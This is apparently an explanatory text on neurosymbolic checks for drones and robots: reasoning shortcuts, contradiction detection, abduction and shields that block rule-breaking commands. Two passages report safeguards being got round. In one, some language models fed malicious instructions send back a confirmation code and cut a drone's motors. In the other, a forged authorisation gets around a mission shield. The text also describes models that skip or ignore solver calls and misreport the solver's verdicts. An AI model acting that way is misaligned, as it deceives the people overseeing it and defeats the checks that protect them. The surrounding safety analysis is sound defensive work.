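### Right answers from swapped digits

A network trained through the logic can get facts wrong in a way that no test of the final answers reveals. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this problem, called a reasoning shortcut, with a car that confuses pedestrians with red lights.

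Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) give an even simpler case in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*. They trained a network on pairs of handwritten digits, all zeros and ones, and told it only whether the two digits were different. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets every answer right. The network learned to answer correctly in all 20 training runs, but in 11 of them it had the digits swapped. More pairs wouldn't have helped, because the swapped network answers every pair correctly.

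A network f turns a picture x into facts, and the rules β turn the facts into an answer. Training checks only whether β(f(x)) is correct. If different facts can lead to the same answer, a sufficiently flexible network can learn the wrong ones and still get a perfect score. Under legal rules, different facts often do lead to the same answer, since a flight can be unlawful for many reasons.

Labelling a few facts directly can help a lot. If two digits add up to 10, they could be any of nine pairs, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes how one labelled picture of each digit can settle which pair is right. It is harder to tell in advance whether a set of rules permits shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly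 in every case.

Attached models are much less exposed to this risk. If a detector learned "person" from labelled photographs, its training would have penalised it for classifying people as red lights. The risk returns if an engineer later adjusts the detector using only verdicts such as "this flight was lawful".

### Is independence to blame?

Researchers disagree about whether the independence assumption also harms training. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, argued that it does, using a traffic light whose red and green lamps are never on together. A network that treats the lamps as independent satisfies this rule with probability

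1 − P(red) × P(green)

The probability that the rule holds reaches 1 only if one of the two lamp probabilities is zero. The network therefore can't fully satisfy the rule while expressing that either lamp might be on, and training pushes it to rule one out without evidence. The paper proves that the same bias towards certainty occurs with other rules.

In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) replied that the bias came from leaving out examples that break the rule. They represented the lamps by handwritten digits. When they included pairs in which both lamps were on, two independent networks learned to recognise the lamps almost perfectly. Without those pairs, the networks always reported both lamps off. A single network that chose among the four combinations did worse, because it favoured one lawful combination whatever the picture showed. Faronius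 and Dos Martires also pointed out that languages such as DeepProbLog can build dependence out of independent facts and rules, as the program with `hidden(p1)` does.

Van Krieken and colleagues addressed this in a 2025 paper, partly with the swapped digits. They argued that the traffic light task has no shortcut when it includes rule-breaking examples, because such an example can only mean that both lamps are on, which teaches the network what "on" looks like. No example in the different-digits task shows the network which digit is which. A network that treats the digits as independent could represent this uncertainty only by giving 0 and 1 a probability of 0.5 each for both digits, but then it would also be uncertain whether the digits differ. A network that scores whole combinations can give 0.5 to "0 and 1" and 0.5 to "1 and 0", which keeps the probability that the digits differ at 1.

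In the experiments, such a network did learn to represent this uncertainty. Its ECE for the digits was about 0.07, compared with 0.55 for the independent network. But it needed a special training objective, and in the traffic-light task it recognised only 76% of the lamps correctly, compared with 99.9% for the independent network. Another design, which read the digits one after the other, did well on either task depending on the objective, but no version both matched the independent network on the lamps and represented the uncertainty about the digits. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025), from the same group, proposes another alternative.

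Both sides accept that added facts can represent dependence. Van Krieken and colleagues object that the fixed programs in common benchmarks don't contain such facts. The published ProMis programs don't contain them either. An engineer who attaches an already trained detector avoids the dispute about training, but still has to write shared facts such as `hidden(p1)` by hand, and can do so only for causes someone has thought of.

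## Detecting false claims through contradiction

Contradictions can reveal even errors that nobody foresaw. If the vision model's claims conflict with each other or with other information, at least one statement must be wrong.

### Paved or pond?

Suppose the drone is looking for a landing site, and its vision model labels a region r1 as paved, but the map shows a pond there:

```
paved_area(r1).
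map_pond(r1).
conflict(X) :- paved_area(X), map_pond(X).
```

Prolog accepts the first two lines together, because nothing in the language rules out a paved pond. An engineer has to write the third line, which relies on the fact that these four statements can't all be true:

1. No place is both paved and a pond.
2. The label and the map refer to the same place.
3. The label is correct.
4. The map is correct.

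If the first two statements are certain, either the label or the map is wrong, but logic doesn't determine which. The model may have mistaken still water for tarmac, or the council may have filled in the pond and built a car park. The second statement can also be false, since a slightly tilted camera can place a real path on top of a real pond. An engineer can set the program to treat the map as certain, and it will then conclude that the label is false, even if the error is in the map.

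The absence of a contradiction proves even less than its presence. Suppose workers dug a pond last year where a car park used to be. The map still shows the car park, and the model labels the water as paved, so the two match even though both are wrong.

Many errors cause no contradiction. In *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024) had vision models give each picture a specific label, such as "T-72", and a general one, such as "tank". The two labels contradict each other if the specific type doesn't belong to the general class. The specific label was wrong for 42.3% of 12,002 everyday pictures, but only 3.0% of the label pairs were contradictory. Contradictions could therefore have revealed at most one in 14 of the wrong specific labels. For pictures of military vehicles, the limit was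 about one in six.

### Where contradictions come from

A drone has several sources of information that might conflict with a label, and each has its own blind spots:

| Source | A contradiction | An error that causes none |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | A "person" 6 metres wide | A bush the size of a person |
| Map | "Paved" where the map shows a pond | "Paved" on a pond newer than the map |
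| Another sensor | A warm body on a lawn labelled empty | A person under a roof that blocks both cameras |
| Earlier pictures | Paving that was water a second ago | Water labelled as paving in every picture |
| Another model | "Vehicle" from one, "pedestrian" from the other | A mistake that both models make |

The multi-frame gate in NeuroSymLand is a check of the fourth kind.

Physical limits are appealing because they don't require a second observation of the same place. *NeSySpec* (Basciano, Antenori and colleagues, 2026) tested how many false claims they can catch by altering the published specifications of aircraft and checking them against known relations between quantities such as thrust, weight and range. An altered record can still describe a physically possible aircraft, for example if the wingspan is only slightly wrong. Of the 1,810 altered records, 613 broke none of the constraints,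 so these checks could not catch them.

Missing information is even harder to catch. In a simulation of deliberate falsification, 74.0% of simple lies passed the check. When the simulated liar could also leave out up to two entries, 96.4% passed. A constraint can only test a stated claim. If a vision model misses a person and reports nothing, the program has no claim to check against infrared camera data. The model should therefore explicitly report empty positions, so that the program can compare those reports with other evidence.

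### The building that the map lacked

In the example from Kohaut and colleagues, ChangeFormer detected a building that OpenStreetMap lacked but missed some construction sites. They point out that such disagreements can reveal errors in either source, because the map can also be more complete than the model's output.

Strictly speaking, these two sources don't contradict each other yet, because a map without the building was correct until somebody built it. The program needs a further rule, for instance that the map is suspect wherever something has changed since the last edit:

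```
map_suspect(X) :- change(X), \+ edited_since(X).
```

This rule would flag the unmapped building but not the missed construction sites, where the model reports no change. If volunteers had already added those sites to the map, a second rule could flag the model's output, because a new building should have appeared as a change. If the sites were also missing from the map, the two sources would agree and neither rule would flag anything.

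Comparing pictures with maps also produces differences that aren't errors. *Operational Change Detection for Geographical Information* (2025) calls the task very difficult, partly because geographic databases often simplify what they show. A building might be a plain rectangle on the map, while the picture shows its porch and bicycle shed. An engineer has to decide how large a difference counts as a contradiction.

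### Which source is wrong?

Fault detection means noticing that something is wrong, and fault identification means working out what it is. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) built monitors for both and tested them on Baidu's self-driving software in a simulator. The monitors compared the outputs of different parts of the system, such as the obstacles found by a camera and by a laser scanner. They usually took less than five milliseconds, and in realistic scenarios they detected failures early enough to stop the car before an accident.

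Detecting the contradiction is often enough for a drone, because it can land somewhere other than r1 without determining whether the label or the map is wrong. But if it avoids every disputed place, it may run out of places to land.

Identification requires more sources. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, apply a result from research on computers with many processors. To identify up to t faulty sources from their disagreements, a system needs at least

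n ≥ 2t + 1

sources. A label and a map are only two, so their disagreement can't identify even one fault. Three sources can be enough to identify one fault, and five to identify two, provided that enough of them check one another. In the paper's example, five processors form a ring and each checks only the next one. This arrangement can identify one fault but not two.

The result also assumes that no more than t sources are wrong. If still water causes the same error in two cameras, they outnumber a correct map, and the program identifies the map as the faulty source. The sources must also distinguish between the possibilities. A sensor that measures only height wouldn't show which claim about r1 is true, because ponds and car parks are both flat.

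### Rejecting as little as possible

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to an explanation for it. Here, the observation is a contradiction, and an explanation is a set of claims that, if false, would account for it. The simplest method is to find the smallest such set. Suppose the label "paved" conflicts with the map, an infrared camera reading and the label from the previous picture. Rejecting the new label resolves all three conflicts, so the method rejects it instead of the other three claims.

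With only one conflict, the smallest set isn't unique, because rejecting either the label or the map is enough. The program can then compare how plausible the explanations are. Suppose that, before the comparison, the label has a 0.9 probability of being right and the map 0.98, and their errors are independent. The contradiction rules out that both are right, which leaves three possibilities:

- Only the label is wrong: 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098
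- Only the map is wrong: 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018
- Both are wrong: 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002

These add up to 0.118. The probability that the label is right is now 0.018 / 0.118, or about 0.15, down from 0.9. The model most likely mistook the pond for paving.

Basciano and colleagues found that plausibility helps a lot in identifying altered entries. Searching for the smallest set of entries to reject, with ties broken at random, identified the altered entry in 30.6% of records. Their own method, which looks for the single change that best restores the whole record, identified it in 59.3%. Detecting the problem was still easier than locating it. The constraint that the method ranked as most violated involved an altered entry in 78.6% of altered records on the same benchmark.

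### Six detectors in bad weather

Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, applied abduction to aerial pictures. They trained six detectors on simulated pictures of a city, one each for rain, snow, fog, dust, falling maple leaves and clear weather. Each detector labelled objects as pedestrians, vehicles, construction or nature. The 15 test sets mixed the weather conditions, so none closely matched the pictures any detector had trained on.

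The main rule, in Prolog notation, is:

```
assign(X, C) :- predicts(M, X, C), accept(M, C),
                \+ error(M, X, C).
```

An object gets a class if a model predicts it, the program accepts that model's predictions for that class, and no error rule applies. A separate constraint forbids giving one object two classes. The software then chooses the `accept` facts that assign the most labels while keeping the share of conflicts below a set limit. For example, it might accept the snow detector's vehicles but reject its pedestrians. If an object still has several labels, the software keeps the one predicted with the highest confidence.

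The method had the highest F1 score on all 15 test sets. On average, it scored 13.6% higher than the best single detector, an increase from about 0.42 to 0.47. On the hardest set it scored 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the best detector and 0.05 for a majority vote.

The same group repeated the experiment with newer detectors in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026), and the advantage over voting disappeared. These are the average F1 scores:

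| Method | 2025 detectors | 2026 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Majority vote | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Abduction | 0.47 | 0.63 |

The 2026 vote counted only the detectors that had found the object. A stricter version, which also counted "no detection" as a vote, scored only 0.46. The score therefore depends heavily on how votes are counted, and the 2025 comparison may have used an unfavourable method.

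Abduction did better than voting when the researchers simulated an attack that made three of the six detectors report the same wrong class for a given share of the objects. With 90% of objects under attack, abduction scored 0.42 and voting 0.35. However, this attack changes only the final label and leaves the detector's internal description of the object intact, which probably makes the false label easier to spot. An attacker who altered the object's appearance could change both the label and the description.

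Both studies used the correct answers to match detections to real objects, and the second also removed detections that matched nothing. A drone in flight doesn't have those answers. The method also chooses only among existing predictions, so it can't add a pedestrian whom all six detectors missed.

Models that rarely contradict each other can still make many errors. In another test, Leiva and colleagues combined a detector for colour images with one for infrared images, both trained on the same scenes. The two almost never disagreed about an object's class (the inconsistency rate was 0.0002), so abduction had almost nothing to resolve. Yet about 21% of the objects in the combined output were wrong, and the system missed about 42% of the real objects.

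### Rules that predict mistakes

The `error` condition in the program comes from learned error-detection rules. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) reviews this approach. An engineer lists conditions that might accompany mistakes, and an algorithm selects those that do in labelled data. In the paper's example, a model labels a car as both a Toyota and American, and the rule marks "Toyota" as an error.

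For aerial pictures, a condition might be that an object's size is far from the average for its class. The 2026 study replaced such hand-written conditions with a measure of how unusual each detection is:

1. It collects the detector's internal descriptions of its training objects, which are lists of 1,024 numbers.
2. It groups the descriptions for each class into three clusters.
3. For a new detection, it measures the distance to the centre of every cluster.
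4. A small statistical model turns these distances into a probability of error.

A "vehicle" label is suspicious if the object's description is far from all the vehicle clusters. The new rules worked about as well as the hand-written ones, with F1 scores within 0.002 of each other. Of the labels they flagged, 74% were wrong, but they caught only 19% of the errors. The two kinds of rule mostly flagged different detections, but using both together didn't help because it removed too many correct labels.

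Removing labels can be dangerous for a drone, because if an error rule deletes a correct `person_below(c2)`, negation as failure treats the position as clear. It would be safer to let these rules delete only claims that make the program more lenient, such as "paved", and to keep a doubtful `person_below` claim in the program until there is better evidence.

Correcting a label is also harder than rejecting it. If "paved" is probably wrong, the second most likely label may be wrong too. Shakarian and colleagues prove that moving objects into a class lowers its precision if they truly belong there less often than the objects already labelled with it.

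Engineers can also use learned constraints to train the vision model. Kricheli and colleagues did this with the everyday pictures. Contradictory pairs fell from 3.0% to 1.7%, but the share of wrong specific labels fell only from 42.3% to 39.9%. Because contradictions fell proportionally much more than errors, they would reveal a smaller share of the errors that remain.

### What passing a check is worth

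Suppose a claim such as "r1 is paved" has a 90% chance of being true, and a check flags 5% of true claims by mistake. How much it helps when a claim passes depends on how many false claims the check catches. For 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true:

| | Check catches 60% of false claims | Check catches 10% of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that pass | 855 | 855 |
| False claims that pass | 40 | 90 |
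| Chance that a passing claim is true | 95.5% | 90.5% |
| True claims flagged | 45 | 45 |
| False claims flagged | 60 | 10 |

In general, if p is the probability that a claim is true, a the share of true claims that the check flags and d the share of false claims that it flags, then

P(true | passed) = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − d))

A drone that requires a 95% probability that a claim is true could rely on a claim that passed the first check but not on one that passed the second. Of the 55 claims the second check flags, 45 are true, so most of the landing sites a drone avoided because of it would be good ones. A check that caught 19% of false claims, as the 2026 error rules did, and flagged 5% of true ones would raise the probability that a passing claim is true to 91.3%.

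Shakarian and colleagues prove more generally that removing flagged claims makes the rest more reliable exactly when the flagged claims are wrong more often than claims overall. Both checks meet this condition, since 57% of the claims the first check flags and 18% of those the second flags are false, compared with 10% of all claims.

Adding rules usually catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (2025) shows this for answers to mathematical problems. One type of rule caught 60.2% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. All three types together caught 74.7% of the errors, but only 48.8% of their flags were correct. The larger set still gave slightly better final answers (87.7% correct instead of 86.0%), because a flag only meant asking a stronger model to try again. A drone with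 enough battery to take another picture can also tolerate many false alarms.

If a second check has the same rates as the first and its results are independent, a claim that passes both has a 98.1% chance of being true. If a common-cause error makes both checks miss the same 40 false claims, the second check adds no reassurance. Likewise, agreement between several translations of a rule adds no reassurance if they all share the same error.

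### When the map is wrong too

The map and the constraints also contain errors, so a claim that contradicts them may still be true. *Fusion of Pervasive RF Data with Spatial Images via Vision Transformers* (2025) lists misplaced and missing buildings as the main problems in OpenStreetMap, and cites research in which about 9% of the mapped outlines matched no real building. Official maps can be worse. *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared roadworks in Berlin with the city's own map portal and found that none of the entries it checked matched the true location. The detector found one site in November 2024 that didn't appear in the portal until late April 2025, so a program that always favored the map would have rejected a correct detection until then.

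An unreliable map can still be a useful check if its errors are independent of the model's. Suppose r1 is either paved or water, the label "paved" is right 90% of the time, and the map is right in 90% of places. Both are right with probability 0.81, and both are wrong with probability 0.01. If they agree, the label therefore has a 0.81 / 0.82 chance of being right, or 98.8%. If they disagree, the label and the map are equally likely to be wrong, and the drone should look again or land elsewhere.

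This benefit disappears if the map's errors are not independent of the model's. Volunteers often trace OpenStreetMap features from aerial pictures, and a dark pond that looks like tarmac could mislead both them and the model. If the map repeated all of the model's mistakes and also made others of its own, a label that the map agreed with would have an 89% chance of being right, slightly less than before the check.

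A map can also be more reliable about some features than others. *An Open-Source Tool for Reproducible Freeway Network Extraction from OpenStreetMap* (2026) compared mapped freeways with aerial pictures and found 20 errors in the number of lanes, but only three ramps wrongly included or left out. Engineers could estimate separate error rates for ponds, buildings and roads, and use them to weigh the explanations for a contradiction.

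Constraints need the same scrutiny. When Basciano and colleagues checked aircraft records without significant alterations, 7.4% of the individual checks still reported a violation. Most of these came from two approximate formulas, one of which calculated lift in cruise flight as if the aircraft still had its maximum take-off weight. Even a seemingly safer constraint, such as "no place is both paved and a pond", can fail, because a car park under 10 centimetres of rainwater is paved and still a bad place to land.

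## Blocking unlawful actions with rules

The label "paved" is correct for the flooded car park, but the drone still shouldn't land there. At the disputed pond, the program may never find out whether the label or the map is wrong, but the drone has to land somewhere. Restricting an action, which means deciding whether a command reaches the motors, is therefore a different task from judging whether to use a claim as a fact. A program can refuse the command while the claim is still in doubt.

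Blocking an action has a drawback, though. A claim can stay undecided until someone needs it, but a drone in the air is always doing something. If the program blocks a landing, the drone keeps flying and uses up its battery.

### One flight at 0.93

Suppose a delivery drone's direct route crosses one position where the program computes a 0.93 probability that the drone complies with the rules. A detour avoids this position but takes 20 seconds longer. Everywhere else the probability is almost 1. The software could veto the direct route outright, add a penalty to it when comparing the routes, or ask a person to approve it.

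A hard veto blocks every position whose probability of being lawful is below a threshold. If that probability is 0.93 on the direct route, a drone with a threshold of 0.95 takes the detour, and would do so even if the detour took 20 minutes. With a threshold of 0.90, it flies straight through, and the 7% chance of a violation has no effect on the route.

A cost makes the position less attractive without closing it. Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2025), in *The Constitutional Controller*, choose the route with the lowest total of

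Σ (−α log P(x) + β J(x))

The sum runs over the positions x on the route. P(x) is the compliance probability, J(x) is another cost such as travel time, and α and β set how much each of them counts. With travel time in seconds, β = 1 and α = 200 (a value invented for this example), a single position adds the following penalty:

| Compliance probability | Penalty in seconds |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.2 |
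| 0.93 | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 139 |
| 0.05 | 599 |

At a probability of 0.93, the penalty is smaller than the 20 seconds the detour would add, so the drone flies through. If the detour added only 10 seconds, the drone would go around. The drone can still fly through a position with a probability of 0.05 if its only other route takes 11 minutes longer, because the penalty becomes infinite only at a probability of zero. It seems sensible to use a veto for likely violations and a penalty to choose among the remaining routes.

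Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the formula treats the errors at different positions as independent. A route with 20 positions beside one building is therefore penalized 20 times for a single possible shift of the map. The penalty also depends on the grid spacing. Halving the spacing between positions doubles the number of penalties but leaves the travel time unchanged, so α needs adjusting.

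Asking for human approval makes sense if a person can find out something that the program can't. If the result is 0.93 because there may be a new building, the operator can check the camera image. The software should therefore show which condition is uncertain along with the number. The operator can also use the approval step to waive a company rule, but not a legal ban. The drone has to wait until the operator responds.

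A person can also supply a rule when asked. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), the robot system's software asks the user for a new hazard description when a dangerous task matches none of the known hazards.

The approval has to come from a person, which is easy to get wrong when a language model gives the commands. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server that checks every command from a language model before the drone receives it. For dangerous commands, such as cutting the motors, the server returns a code, and the model has to repeat the command with that code. This stops accidental commands, but in simulated missions with malicious instructions, some models sent the code back and cut the motors. The fixed limits on altitude, speed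 and area held throughout, and no drone left the permitted zone in 110 trials designed to make it do so.

### Five premises

An approved action is certain to be lawful only if five premises hold:

| Premise | A failure in the park | Can logic establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are faithful | The rule leaves out the people underneath | Only that code matches a formal specification |
| The facts are true | The detector misses someone under a tree | No |
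| The solver is sound | A bug makes the query succeed for c2 | Yes |
| Every action goes through the check | A "follow me" mode steers the drone without a query | Only for a declared list of commands |
| The verdict controls the motors | The program approves c1, but the drone drifts over c2 | Only for the software, not for the flight |

Together they imply that any action the motors carry out is lawful. Every action goes through the check, and the motors carry out only what the program approves. A sound solver approves only what follows from the rules and the facts, and here the facts are true and the rules agree with the law.

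Logic can establish the solver's soundness because a solver can return a certificate with its answer, which lets people check the answer without trusting the solver. If the solver answers that some formulas can all be true together, the certificate is a list of values that makes them true, and a very simple program can check it. If it answers that they can't, the certificate is a proof that a checker can follow step by step.

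Proofs can also make it easier to check the rules. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a formal specification of a policy in Lean, a program that checks compliance, and a proof that the program always agrees with the specification. People then only have to compare the specification with the written policy, which is less work than reading the code but doesn't help if the policy itself is incomplete. On simulated customer service tasks for a telecom company, checks based on the written policy raised a small model's success rate from 32% to 42%. The rate reached 71% after the researchers studied failed attempts and added rules that the policy had left out or stated too loosely. For example, the policy allowed "at most" 2 GB of extra data where the task required exactly 2 GB.

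A weaker premise may be enough for the facts. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction to build a set of possible situations, then uses that set to restrict the available actions. The guarantee is local, so it doesn't cover the whole flight. If each set has a 0.95 probability of containing the true situation and errors are independent, all 20 sets on a 20-step flight would be right only 36% of the time. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) adds that the agent's own control can invalidate the guarantee by changing the data. For instance, a drone that climbs whenever it is unsure will photograph people from higher up than in the pictures the engineer used to set the threshold.

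Commands missing from the rules are a practical problem too. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, found three commands that could put a record in a restricted place without triggering their location rule. Ramos Silva and Burke use an automatic test to check that every command that can affect the drone has a rule or a written reason for an exemption. Such a test can't cover commands that reach the drone through another channel, such as a hand-held radio controller.

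Even if every command goes through the check, the program and the motors may interpret it differently. Altitude can mean height above sea level or above the take-off point, and some systems measure it downwards. Ramos Silva and Burke report five cases in their code where mixing these up had turned "20 m above home" into an order to fly underground. A program could correctly approve 20 metres while the drone received a different height.

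### Should every answer pass a symbolic check?

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that neural networks need a symbolic check when someone can state the constraints exactly, checking an answer takes much less computation than finding one, and violations have serious consequences. Their main example is Sudoku. A network called SATNet solved 98.3% of puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in, which resembled its training data, but only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34, although the rules were the same. A simple program can check a finished grid in less than a microsecond.

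In this design, the network proposes an answer and a checker tests it. If the answer breaks a constraint, the checker reports which one, and the network tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, an ordinary solver takes over and either finds an answer or proves that none exists. Every answer the system returns has passed a symbolic check, so it satisfies the encoded constraints however poor the network is.

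Kong and colleagues reply to four objections:

- *Larger models will learn to satisfy the constraints.* Even a model that is right 99.9% of the time gives no proof that a particular answer is right, and the check costs almost nothing.
- *Models can call a solver themselves.* They sometimes skip the call, translate the problem wrongly or ignore the result, so the software has to force the call and treat the result as final.
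- *Real constraints are too messy.* Engineers can check the constraints that they are able to state and put a cost on softer ones, because partial certification is better than none.
- *Language models can translate the rules or judge the answers.* Translated rules still need a sound checker, and a model that acts as the judge can't give a guarantee.

The reply about larger models doesn't depend on how good the models are, so it matters less that some of the evidence is old, such as GPT-5's score of 33% on difficult Sudokus. The reply about solver calls is less complete. A forced call prevents a model from skipping or ignoring the solver, but the solver will still solve the wrong problem if the translation is wrong. Partial certification can also mislead. If a ProMis program has no height limit, an operator might take its approval to mean that the whole flight is lawful.

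Sudoku also makes the problem unusually easy, because the rules are complete and the given digits are certain. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that when a network has to read the digits from pictures, the errors occur in reading the digits rather than in solving the puzzle. They also cite code generation, where a model that tested and revised its own programs got 91% of them right. The rest were wrong despite this check, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. A drone's rules and facts seem closer to those in code generation than to those in Sudoku.

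### A drone that doubts its own steering

The drone may also stray from its approved route. The Constitutional Controller adds this error to the calculation. From test flights, a neural network learns how far the drone tends to stray from its planned position at different speeds, headings and controller settings. Kohaut and colleagues call this self-doubt. The controller then averages the compliance probability over the positions where the drone might really be:

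P_θ = ∫ P(x) δ(x | θ) dx

Here θ stands for conditions such as speed, δ is the learned distribution of the drone's actual position, and P(x) is the mission landscape's value at x.

For example, suppose a drone must stay more than 10 cm from a block and plans to pass it at 15 cm. If its typical error at low speed is 2 cm, it keeps the required distance with a probability of 0.994. If the error grows to 8 cm at high speed, the probability falls to 0.73. The rule and the map haven't changed, but the fast route now costs more. (The errors are invented, and the calculation assumes a normal distribution.)

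The researchers tested the controller indoors with a Crazyflie, a very small quadcopter, which flew back and forth between two landing pads. SAM 2, a vision model that outlines objects in images, located coloured blocks that stood for different rules. The drone had to avoid flying over red blocks, stay more than 10 cm from yellow ones and fly slower than 0.8 metres per second over green ones. Software turned the outlines into a map with a fixed allowance for position errors.

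For comparison, the drone flew routes planned with ProMis, which used the same rules, map and cost weights but no self-doubt. Each system made 45 flights, 15 at each of three fixed speeds. ProMis always took the short route past the yellow blocks and crashed in 11 flights, all at the highest speed. The Constitutional Controller chose longer routes when necessary and never crashed. When it could also choose the speed, it slowed down for the green blocks and accelerated afterwards.

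Both systems had the same rules and obstacles, so the improvement came from modelling the control error. At the highest speed, the system without this modelling crashed in 11 of 15 flights and the other never crashed, which is too large a difference to attribute to luck. But all the flights used a single small course, and the drone had made practice flights under similar conditions. Outdoors, gusts of wind could push it further off course than in any test flight. The experiment also provides little evidence about SAM 2's errors, because a block missing from the map would have been missing for both systems.

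The rules still counted as a cost in choosing the route. Kohaut and colleagues note that with a lower α, their controller might accept the riskier route too.

### Rules about what happens next

Some rules concern the order of events, so a program can't enforce them by checking one position at a time. Linear temporal logic can express such rules. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) uses it to specify conditions that must always hold, events that must happen eventually and the order of a robot's actions. For a drone, three rules might be:

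```
G !over_assembly
!takeoff U clearance
G (over_person -> F !over_person)
```

`G` means "always", `U` "until", `F` "eventually" and `!` "not". The first rule forbids flight over an assembly, and the second forbids take-off before clearance. The third requires a drone above a person to move away eventually. With a time limit on `F`, such as five seconds, this rule comes close to the EU duty to keep the time above uninvolved people as short as possible.

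A runtime monitor checks such rules while the machine operates. Some monitors only report violations, like the onboard monitor that found self-driving vehicles crossing lane markings. A shield blocks or changes an action that would break a rule before it happens.

Kekatos and colleagues designed a shield for language models that help plan military missions. In one scenario, a model requests protected medical status for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo and then orders the crossing. Each step looks acceptable on its own, but together they misuse the medical emblem. The shield tries each command on a copy of its world model and passes it on only if the result breaks no rule. It always refuses a definite violation. If the evidence is less certain, it refuses the command or asks the operator, depending on the setting.

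In simulation, a planner with no knowledge of the rules broke them in most missions when the shield was off and in none when it was on. About four in five missions in which the shield refused a command still reached a lawful outcome. However, the researchers wrote both the rules and the scenarios, and a forged authorisation got around one of the rules.

Intervening before a violation is imminent can cost many more completed tasks. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old, control a simulated household robot. One of their examples is a rule that the robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The software records which predicates are true at each step of 30 trial runs per task and counts how often one combination leads to another. From these counts, it estimates the probability that the robot will stay safe.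 If the estimate falls below a threshold, the software stops the robot or asks the model to reconsider. These were the results:

| Response | Unsafe runs (%) | Completed tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63 | 59.38 |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35 | 41.14 |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.20 | 20.31 |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60 | 10.42 |
| Reconsider below 0.9 | 14.07 | 47.74 |

Without a monitor, the rates of unsafe runs and completed tasks add up to about 100%, so every run seems to have ended in one of those two ways. At the strictest stopping threshold, about 87% of runs ended safely but without completing the task. Asking the model to reconsider preserved most of the completed tasks but allowed more than five times as many unsafe runs as stopping the robot did.

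A high threshold isn't always usable. When Wang, Poskitt and colleagues applied the method to a self-driving simulator, a threshold of 0.3 flagged none of the safe runs, 0.5 flagged 75% of them, and 0.7 flagged them all. A vehicle that required this estimate to reach 0.95 would hardly ever move.

### When every option is forbidden

Suppose the drone is hovering at c2 when a crowd gathers underneath. It is not allowed to hover over the crowd or land on it, and every route away passes over more people. A program that can only veto actions will reject all of these options, but the drone still has to do one of them.

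The simplest solution is a fixed fallback. The server that Ramos Silva and Burke built sends the drone home if its battery falls to 25% or it leaves the permitted area, and lands it if the battery falls to 10%. If information about the drone's state is missing or out of date, the server rejects take-off and new routes but still accepts commands to hold position, return or land. The language model is not involved in the automatic actions, and an emergency landing needs no confirmation code. These defaults are reasonable, but battery level can't be used to tell whether there are people below the drone when it lands.

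A better program would rank the violations and choose the least serious. For the drone at c2, it could first minimise the risk of hitting someone, then the time spent above people, and then breaches of the operator's own rules. It would reject landing on the crowd and take the quickest way out. This choice is supported by the EU duty to keep the time above people short, and in the United States the pilot may break a rule to the extent an emergency requires. Lawyers and engineers should agree on the ranking before the flight, because there will be no time to discuss it once the drone is above the crowd.

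It is safer still to avoid dead ends in advance. In He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, a language model writes a plan as a set of states with conditions for moving between them. Before the plan starts, a theorem prover checks every state s for a way out:

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

Σ(s) is everything the plan guarantees in that state, and g₁ to gₙ are the conditions for leaving it. A drone plan that continues only if landing site A or landing site B is free would fail, because nothing guarantees that either is free. The model would have to add another option, such as flying back to a reserved site. While the plan runs, a monitor blocks any command that breaks a rule, and the model can use the remaining plan to find what it can do instead.

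He and colleagues tested Soteria on office and customer service tasks, not on robots. On airline bookings, Claude Opus 4.6 with Soteria completed 88% of tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. They found no violations in any test, but they measured this with the same rules that the monitor enforced, and they corrected some of those rules while reviewing the results. On longer tasks with files and documents, the model completed 18.6% with Soteria. Without any protection it completed 30.2%, but only 11.6% without a violation.

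The proof also holds only if every tool works as described. If a dog runs onto the reserved landing site, the plan no longer has a guaranteed way out, and the drone has to use its ranking again.

### A correct verdict, wrongly reported

A language model often reports the solver's verdict to the operator, and it can misreport it. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) call this the narration gap. It differs from scope laundering, where a model presents its own judgement as a logical result, because here the solver has given the model the correct answer. A certificate proves that the verdict is right, but not that the model reported it correctly.

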